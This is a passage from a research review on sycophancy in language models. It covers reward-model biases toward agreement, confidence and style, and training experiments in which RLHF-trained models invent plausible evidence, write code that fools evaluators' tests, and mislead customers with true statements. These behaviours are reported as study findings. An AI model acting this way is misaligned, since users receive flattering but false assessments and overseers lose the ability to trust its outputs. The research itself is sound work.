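To test the conflict directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. They sorted these into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In every test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts by a model instructed to deceive people persuasively. The correction was either a bare sentence, such as "I don't think that's right", or a paragraph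 explaining the error.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence that it favors falsehood, because the agreeing response was a full paragraph and the bare correction was one sentence. Explained corrections usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but at the hardest level the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the difficulty rose. They were judging replies to someone else, so a wish to be agreed with can't explain their mistakes. Either the false argument persuaded them or they already believed the misconception.

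The design probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Sharma and colleagues selected the most convincing of thousands of false responses but describe no similar selection for the corrections. The hardest level also includes debatable items, such as the claim that we are in a "sleep loss epidemic", and they acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. Still, rating a review of a business plan is usually more like the hard cases than the easy ones, because the rater has no settled answer to remember.

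### When the user deserves agreement

Later studies looked for subtler kinds of agreement. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark drawn mainly from requests for advice, and scored responses for three ways of saving the user's face: validation (affirming the user's feelings or perspective), indirectness (hedging where clear guidance was possible) and framing (accepting the user's premises without question). They applied these measures to pairs of responses to 1,445 advice queries from three preference datasets, and to 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

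| | Advice queries: preferred | Advice queries: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Validation** | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| **Indirectness** | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| **Framing** | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are small but statistically significant, while the differences in framing are not significant. Raters therefore slightly favoured a softer manner but showed no detectable preference for responses that accepted the user's premises. This is partly reassuring for the baker, whose plan fails because of a false premise. The preference for indirectness is less welcome because it rewards responses that obscure the bad news.

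Some of the validation may also be ordinary kindness. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test of sycophancy, points out that ELEPHANT's validation scorer flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even when a correct and independent reply follows.

The earlier studies also did not establish whether the user was right. If most users' claims are sound, raters who only want accurate responses will appear to reward agreement. To address this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader label each claim's validity, then place the responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 items, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

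They examined three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between responses as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on responses to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which was collected to study differences in values, annotators in five countries chose between responses. The preferred and rejected responses were often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

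The next table shows the result for each kind of claim the user made. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| About the user's own actions or work, valid | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
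| About the user's own actions or work, unverifiable | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' preference for agreement appears in cases where the user was right. This weakens the claim that raters teach models to flatter, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model could still learn from these cases to associate agreement in general with reward. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters also favoured agreement with claims about the user's own actions or work that nobody else could verify, such as the baker's impression that customers are loyal.

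The largest figure in the table, +23.4, comes from Chatbot Arena voters judging responses to invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which might include a user's insistence on being blameless in a family quarrel. The voters had written the prompts themselves, so the result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that such raters favour agreement more. But it isn't a clean test, because the datasets also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses. Across all claims, the gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF.

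These differences also limit what anyone can infer about the models now in use. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and the comparisons that companies collect today are mostly private. Even the direction of the effect on invalid moral claims differs across three public datasets, so there is little reason to assume that a private one resembles any of them.

### How reward models score corrections

A reward model can be more or less biased than the raters it learned from. Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on factual questions where a user pressured the model, either by suggesting a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure or by asking "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer. For every prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to endorse the user's error and 64 under instructions to correct it, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

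The agreeing responses had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The proportions were similar across question sets and reward model designs.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the reward gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They separated the prompts with a positive gap from those with a negative one, and applied best-of-N to responses from a model trained on written examples to follow instructions. As N grew, agreement with the user's error became more common on the prompts with a positive gap and less common on the rest, as the theorems predict. So the same reward model can make responses more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others. They had measured the gaps on responses from a different model, which suggests that the direction of the change depends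 at least partly on the question rather than on one model's way of writing.

The 30–40% figure applies to trivia and common misconceptions, where a correct answer exists and a reward model may have learned it. Nobody has shown that it holds for business plans or draft chapters. The responses were also written to specification, so they probably took clearer positions than a model's usual responses, which often mix correction with encouragement.

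In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it gave its highest reward to the correct answer when the user suggested nothing. They then added a user's suggestion, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and recorded how often the model favoured the suggested answer. The last column divides the rate for right suggestions by the rate for wrong ones.

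| Reward model | Favours a wrong suggestion | Favours a right suggestion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% | 1.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% | 1.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 1.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 2.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 4.0 |

The ratio means the same here as it did for an assessor's praise. The odds that the user is right don't change when the oldest model favours the user's answer, but they quadruple when Skywork-Qwen-8B does. The newer models are clearly better, but even the best one favours the user's wrong answer in about a quarter of the cases where it would otherwise have ranked the correct answer first.

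Sycophancy may not account for all of these errors. If a reward model already ranks the correct answer first, its ranking should not change when a user suggests that same answer. Yet four of the five models then favoured the correct answer less than 97% of the time. Some of the changes in ranking may therefore come from sensitivity to any change in the prompt.

Reward models also score responses differently when the user asks for honesty. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a request for accurate and objective responses, regardless of the user's opinions. Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 reward model then produced less sycophantic responses than it did without the request. Even without the request, selection reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, so a reward model that sometimes favours flattery can still improve on the model whose responses it selects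 from.

How much choosing the top-ranked response reduces sycophancy depends on how well the reward model ranks responses. For each of the hardest misconceptions, the team drew 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The response that the Claude 2 reward model ranked highest was sycophantic for about 75% of the misconceptions. An idealised reward model that always ranked truthful responses above sycophantic ones reduced this to about 25%, presumably because none of the responses to the remaining misconceptions was truthful.

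### Confidence, length and style

Like agreement, confidence is a surface feature that can earn reward without improving an assessment. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and left others plain. All five reward models they tested scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, whereas an ideal model would do the opposite. When the hedge was on the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

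They also labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and checked which label earned the most reward. Ideally, high confidence would earn the most only when the answer was correct. The correlation between the favoured label and correctness was 0.35 for the best reward model and almost zero for the worst, where 1 is perfect. Training on such rewards encourages a model to sound sure of the bakery's prospects, whatever its own estimate is.

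This fault was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracted it before the model computed the reward. The bias against hedging shrank in all five models, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same approach failed for sycophancy. Every adjustment that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks, which suggests that the network's representation of agreement overlaps with useful information about quality.

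Correcting a bias in reward models can produce the opposite bias. Reward models have often favoured long responses, and developers have curated their data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues tested whether the problem persisted by comparing wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers of about 170 words, and then with the same correct answers padded to about 480 words. The older DeBERTa model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A correction aimed at flattery could also overshoot and reward needless criticism.

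*One Bias After Another* uses known answers to determine which response the reward model should have preferred. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead compared reward models with people. They used a language model to make responses longer, more heavily formatted, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer. They also rewrote the original responses, so that both responses in each pair showed the effects of rewriting. For 100 pairs per feature, three people chose the response they preferred.

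Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of these comparisons, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. They favoured responses with many broad claims over those with a few specific ones much more often than people did. A vague review of the bakery plan would include remarks about "strengthening customer relationships" instead of the figure for how long subscribers stay.

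Reward models can amplify a moderate human preference, such as the one for lists. In a sample of the models' training data, raters chose the response with lists or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The reward models favoured the more structured response in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. The two sets of pairs differ, so the increase isn't an exact measure of amplification. The people in the study also liked structure, and disagreed with the reward models only about 15% of the time.

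The reward models favoured flattering responses about as often as people did, but language models acting as judges favoured them more. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the same responses, the models picked the flattering one in roughly 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. These models are now old, but the result still matters because developers also use AI judges to provide training signals. Replacing human raters with a model doesn't automatically remove the bias and can make it worse.

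The instructions given to a judge can also lead it to reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team had searched for 20 qualities likely to cause trouble, so these rubrics don't show how often the problem occurs. When the team picked 20 qualities at random, sycophancy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

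Public rankings based on people's votes also give developers a commercial reason to please voters. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how users of Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, give two anonymous models a prompt and choose the response they find more helpful. The site uses these votes to score each model. The paper warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

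*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. A few companies could test several variants privately and withdraw any scores they disliked. Picking the variant with the highest score is a form of best-of-N, with voters in place of the reward model. If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would exceed their true score by about two standard errors on average, by luck alone. If they differed in style, selection would favour whichever style voters liked.

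Access to the site's data can also raise a model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited additional data from the arena could improve performance by up to a relative 112% on a test drawn from the same kinds of prompts. The paper interprets this as fitting to the arena rather than a gain in general quality. The number of variants shows why a high place on the leaderboard is poor evidence of sound judgement, though it doesn't show how much style contributed to any Llama 4 score.

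### From a biased reward to a biased model

Most of these studies didn't train a model on the preferences they measured, and a model trained on biased preferences doesn't necessarily learn the bias. The starting model may show little of the bias for training to amplify, or truthfulness may earn enough reward to outweigh the advantage of agreeing with the user.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small open models whose developers had published the checkpoints and training recipes. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user. For all three models, the responses marked as preferred in the preference data activated this pattern more strongly, on average, than the rejected ones. Yet when the team ran three sycophancy benchmarks before and after preference training, the score rose in only four of the nine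 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier stages, in which the models learned from general text and from examples of good responses.

Human preferences may still be partly to blame. Larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of those examples. Some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found before preference training could therefore have come from the preferences of raters who judged the larger models' responses.

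## Training experiments: what changes when a model is optimised for approval

Researchers can study the effect of preference training directly by training a copy of a model for human approval and giving both versions the same test. Any reliable difference must come from the training, but researchers need a further comparison to show which part of the training caused it.

### More convincing, but no more accurate

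*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model picked between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, on average) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The starting models had 7 billion parameters each and had already learned from examples of good answers or programs.

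For the reading questions, the team tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for code, so the team simulated one. People in a pilot study checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the simulation rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the problem's official tests (there were 34 on average). The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

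Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The judges didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

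| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise in approval (points)** | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| **Evaluators' error rate** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| **Acceptance of wrong outputs** | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than chance. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't affect it.

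Carelessness doesn't explain the higher error rates. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% of readers with the general reward and 90% of programmers.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more plausible and in one case included a set of economic statistics. It also selected fragments of the real passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for one. In programming, evaluators ran three to five tests of their own. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all of them, but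 the starting model's usually failed the first. On one problem that both versions got wrong, the program that fooled the evaluator passed only 27% of the official tests, while the other passed 58%. The trained model's code was also more tangled, so people relied on tests instead of reading it.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect reward. These models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The persuasiveness of the models trained on the imperfect reward therefore came from that reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

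Three minutes is very little time for a passage that takes perhaps 15 minutes to read. The programming reward was also bound to favour programs that pass only simple tests, although it resembled what real evaluators checked. Models of this size were weak even by 2024 standards.

### When the model could not have known

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had set out to build on the experiment, raised a more serious criticism. They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens during training. Using GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, they estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened versions. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check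 it against the passage.

Under these conditions, trying to answer correctly does little to raise a model's reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and wrote an argument for it.

They then corrected the experiment that used the general reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, which required a newer model with room for longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy fell back to little better than chance, although it no longer declined as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the improvement, but the original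 result also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

The rebuttal is incomplete because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time might still argue persuasively for its wrong answers. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, since its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has rerun it with the full text. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team says the reward models' limited information was deliberate, because human judges often can't check everything either. The original paper doesn't mention this.

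The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading when the facts are available to both the model and the reward. It is better evidence about cases where neither has them, as is often true of business plan reviews. If nobody has a reliable figure for how long the baker's subscribers will stay, training may improve the model's argument without making its estimate more accurate.

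### Claims that drift away from beliefs

A model that lacks the facts can at least admit it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether training for satisfaction makes a model less likely to do so. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. This is a question about honesty more than truthfulness, so the team needed to compare what a model claims with what it believes. For each statement, they took the probability p that the model assigned to it in a multiple-choice question as its belief, and recorded its explicit claim y as 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

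1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they have little to do with each other. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because its claims would follow its beliefs in reverse.

In the main experiment, customers in a simulated shop could see prices but not features, and asked an assistant for a product with a particular feature. The assistant's information confirmed that the cheapest product had the feature, ruled this out, or did neither. Liang and colleagues compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows what Llama-3-8b told customers.

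| Assistant's information | Claims the feature is there | Says it is uncertain | Claims the feature is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature present** | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| **Unknown** | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| **Feature missing** | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

More than 80% of the trained model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, and its Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model stop reporting the information it had about the products, rather than making that information less accurate.

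Training made the assistant's claims that the feature was there much less informative to customers, by the same arithmetic used earlier for an assessor's praise. Before training, such a claim multiplied the odds that the feature was present by 87.5/11.8, or about 7.4. After training, it multiplied them by only 1.4, so customers should have mostly ignored it. Claims that the feature was missing became much rarer, but customers should still have taken them seriously, because the trained model made them about 20 times as often when the feature was missing as when it was present.

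The trained assistant also did more of what the team calls paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, paltering and unsupported claims harmed customers' purchases about equally. After training, the estimated harm per response with paltering nearly doubled, making it the most damaging of the four kinds of misleading language the team measured.

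The change partly carried over to other settings. Across 2,400 scenarios with 100 different kinds of assistant, each of the four kinds of misleading language became about 8–10% more frequent, far less than the 27–58% increases in the shop. An AI judge identified the misleading language, and people given the same task agreed only slightly with one another, so small differences may be unreliable. The measure of belief is also imperfect, because it relies on multiple-choice answers from the same trained model.

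The shop also makes it unusually easy to win approval by misleading people. A customer who is falsely told that the cheapest product has every feature is pleased at once and learns the truth only later. Feedback collected after the customer had used the product might have rewarded different claims. The experiment shows that this reward made these two models less honest, but not that every reward based on approval would.

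### Training for warmth

Optimising for approval might also reduce accuracy by changing a model's style. Raters slightly prefer a softer manner, and people often avoid contradicting others when they adopt one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a model that learns a softer manner also learns to avoid contradicting people.

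Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 model responses from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their content. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses, without using preference training. They asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

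The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The gap between the warm and original versions widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

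To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. Warm responses were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect on error from 7.4 points to 7.0. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

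These controls make it unlikely that further training alone caused the damage, but they don't fully separate warmth from other changes in the training responses. The team checked only a random sample of 50 rewritten responses against the originals, so some of the others may have lost a caveat or softened a correction, and the models could have learned to do the same. The warm and cold styles may also differ in ways other than warmth.

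The experiment shows that a model can give more false answers without being rewarded for them. It doesn't show how much warmer preference training makes a model, or whether the same loss of accuracy would occur if the reward also depended on accuracy. Most of the questions had definite answers, but the team also found early signs that warm models giving personal advice were more likely to affirm users when they shouldn't. This matters for the baker, who may be anxious about the plan and say so.

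### Sycophancy before preference training

Training for approval can't be the only source of sycophancy if models are already sycophantic before preference training. In the 2022 Anthropic study quoted earlier, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models, which had learned only to predict text, already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in pretrained models with at least 62 billion parameters, and learning to follow instructions increased it. Both teams found more sycophancy in larger models. But the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

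Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that such studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of 7- and 8-billion-parameter open models from five families, covering training stages from the pretrained model to the released one. Using multiple-choice questions, they measured how strongly a model favoured its preferred answer over a wrong one, and how much of that preference disappeared when the prompt included a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

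A model changes its answer only if a suggestion outweighs that answer's lead over the alternative. Suppose a pretrained model prefers the right answer by 1 unit and a suggestion moves it 2 units towards the wrong one, so it switches. If later training raises the lead to 5 and the effect of the suggestion to 3, the model keeps its answer, even though the suggestion now influences it more. In the real models, training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20. The released models therefore changed their answers less often, although they were no less open to influence, and their wrong answers also became harder to correct.

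Every pretrained model already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Some of this movement isn't deference, because merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement.

The pattern was different when users pushed back in conversation. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user named an alternative answer instead, the models that had gone through later training switched to it in 61–100% of cases. The exception was the released Qwen2.5 model, which usually kept its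 firmest answers even then, so later training doesn't necessarily make a model give way every time.

Preference training didn't consistently make models give way more often. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave way most often after learning from written examples, and preference training then reduced this. In the OLMo 2 family, the model gave way more often after every stage of training. Yao and colleagues read only the letter of each answer, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length or write open-ended reviews.

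Yang and colleagues, whose work on preference data is discussed earlier, tracked three model families through training with a wider range of tests. The pushback test measures how often a model drops a correct answer after a rebuttal, and the opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated views. The advice test measures how often it validates the user, avoids clear guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

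| Test | Model | Pretrained | After written examples | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pushback** | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| **Opinion** | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
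| **Advice** | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The advice test is the one most like reviewing somebody's plan. Scores on it were 27 to 35 points higher after training on written examples than in the pretrained models, and preference training changed them by at most 4 points. The largest increase in the table after the written-examples stage was in OLMo 3's score on the opinion test. It rose from 81.8 to 93.5 in a final stage that used verifiable rewards, so such rewards evidently don't guarantee a more independent model.

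The pretrained models' high pushback scores seem to conflict with the results of Yao and colleagues, but the rebuttals differed. Yang and colleagues used a series of rebuttals in which the later ones offered reasons and citations, so a model might have changed its answer because of what looked like evidence. Pretrained models also produce more garbled text, which makes their scores less reliable.

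Yang and colleagues suggest that the written examples cause most of the models' tendency to agree. The models saw 7 to 43 times as many written examples as preference examples, and in all three model families, the four datasets that most strongly activated the internal pattern for agreement consisted of written examples. Because the team didn't retrain any model without those datasets, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

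### Changing only the comparisons

To isolate the effect of preference training, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, changed the preferences used to train OLMo 3 and left everything else alone. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly at first, then objected to the answers in 11 different ways. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

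In nearly half of the pairs in this data, OLMo's developers treated the response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than that from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B. Human raters didn't choose the preferred response in any of the pairs. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time when Blank and colleagues trained it on the Qwen pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped the labels so that the small model's responses counted as better.

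The researchers repeated the training with 15 pairs of models as the sources of preferred and rejected responses. The ratio between the two sources' rates of sycophancy accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate of sycophancy. Training OLMo 3 to imitate only the preferred responses produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that training on both did, so the contrast with the rejected responses made a large difference.

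The data would have looked harmless. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one exchange. A user corrected a fact in just 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples, and none of those 11 showed the model giving in to a false objection. Removing every visibly sycophantic response would therefore have changed almost nothing.

Tülu 3's official preference training, which used GPT-judged pairs of responses from a varied pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the same method, starting model and prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from the large and small Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

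This is evidence against the idea that any training on preferences produces sycophancy. It also weakens the view that sycophancy comes entirely from raters' liking for agreement, since humans did not directly make the choices in these comparisons. Swapping the labels is not a practical remedy, however, because training a model to prefer a much weaker model's responses would probably make it worse in other ways.

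The swap and the control that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness are the best causal evidence available, because in both cases the researchers changed the training signal and the behaviour changed with it. Comparisons between successive training stages can show when sycophancy appears, but they can't isolate its cause, because each stage brings new data, a new objective and more training. Nearly all of these results come from open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The warmth experiments included larger models but tested a different kind of training. The companies behind the leading assistants don't publish the intermediate versions that outsiders would need for the same comparisons. None of these experiments trained a model on people's ratings of reviews of their own work and then checked its verdicts on work of known quality.

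## Tests of models as assessors

Although few outsiders can retrain a commercial model, anyone can test it for bias by sending it the same piece of work twice and changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. These tests can't show where a bias came from, but they cover the assistants people actually ask for advice.

### The same text with a different owner

The simplest test of models as assessors is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants from 2023 to comment on solutions to mathematics problems, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with one extra sentence, in which the user claimed to like the text, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones.

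The assistants were often kinder about a text that the user claimed to like or to have written, and harsher about one that the user disliked. Tact, which an author can reasonably expect, might explain the extra kindness, but it doesn't explain the harshness. The measure counts how often the comments became more positive, not by how much, so one added compliment counts the same as a reversed verdict. The test therefore shows that the feedback depended on the user's feelings, but it doesn't show how often the underlying opinion changed.

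### Both sides of a quarrel

Models' judgments of quarrels are harder to test because there is no agreed correct answer. If a model clears a user whom most people would blame, it may be flattering the user or applying different moral standards. Cheng and colleagues designed part of their ELEPHANT benchmark to separate these explanations. They took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault, choosing posts whose writers had been cleared. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view, then asked 11 models to judge the two versions separately, answering only whether the writer was in the wrong.

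A model with unusual moral standards might blame the person Reddit cleared, but it should then clear the other person. A model that clears both is siding with whoever tells the story. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

These figures depend heavily on GPT-4o's retelling. To make the second version sound natural, GPT-4o may have added excuses or dropped the worst details, and a fair judge who heard only that version might clear the writer too. The forced choice also prevents models from answering that neither party did anything wrong. And because only clearing both writers counts against a model, one that blamed every writer would get a perfect score.

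Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer one of the parties. The share of pairs in which both sides received emotional validation fell from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for Llama-3.3-70B, perhaps partly because the user no longer needed comforting. The verdicts changed little. GPT-4o cleared both parties in 35% of pairs, down from 40%, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 68%, up from 67%.

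This suggests that much of the 48% comes from the models accepting whichever account they are given, even when its author is absent, rather than from trying to please the person asking. If so, the baker gains little by pretending that the bakery plan belongs to a friend. Including the facts that a sceptical bank clerk would bring up would help more.

### When the user objects

An assessor also has to decide what to do when somebody disputes its verdict. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, they selected questions that another model had answered differently, and kept the other model's reasoning as the rival case. Whenever the tested model's first answer was wrong, the rival answer was right. They aimed for an even split between right and wrong first answers.

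The model then saw the same rival answer under two conditions. In the rebuttal condition, the model answered first, then received the rival answer with its full reasoning in a second message. In the judging condition, it saw the question and both answers together and picked the more accurate one.

Seven of the eight models gave up correct answers more often after a rebuttal than when judging, although the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. Llama-4-Maverick gave them up in 49.6% of cases after a rebuttal and 25.7% when judging. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.5% and 13.4%. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, at 26.8% after a rebuttal and 35.7% when judging.

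Deference to the user may not be the whole explanation. Kim and Khashabi worded the rebuttal as a request to assess some reasoning, without mentioning that the user believed it. The rival answer also came last and on its own, which could make it more persuasive whoever sent it. To study more personal wording, they tried several other forms of challenge. The table shows averages over the eight models.

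| How the rival answer arrived | Gives up a right answer | Gives up a wrong answer | Ratio |
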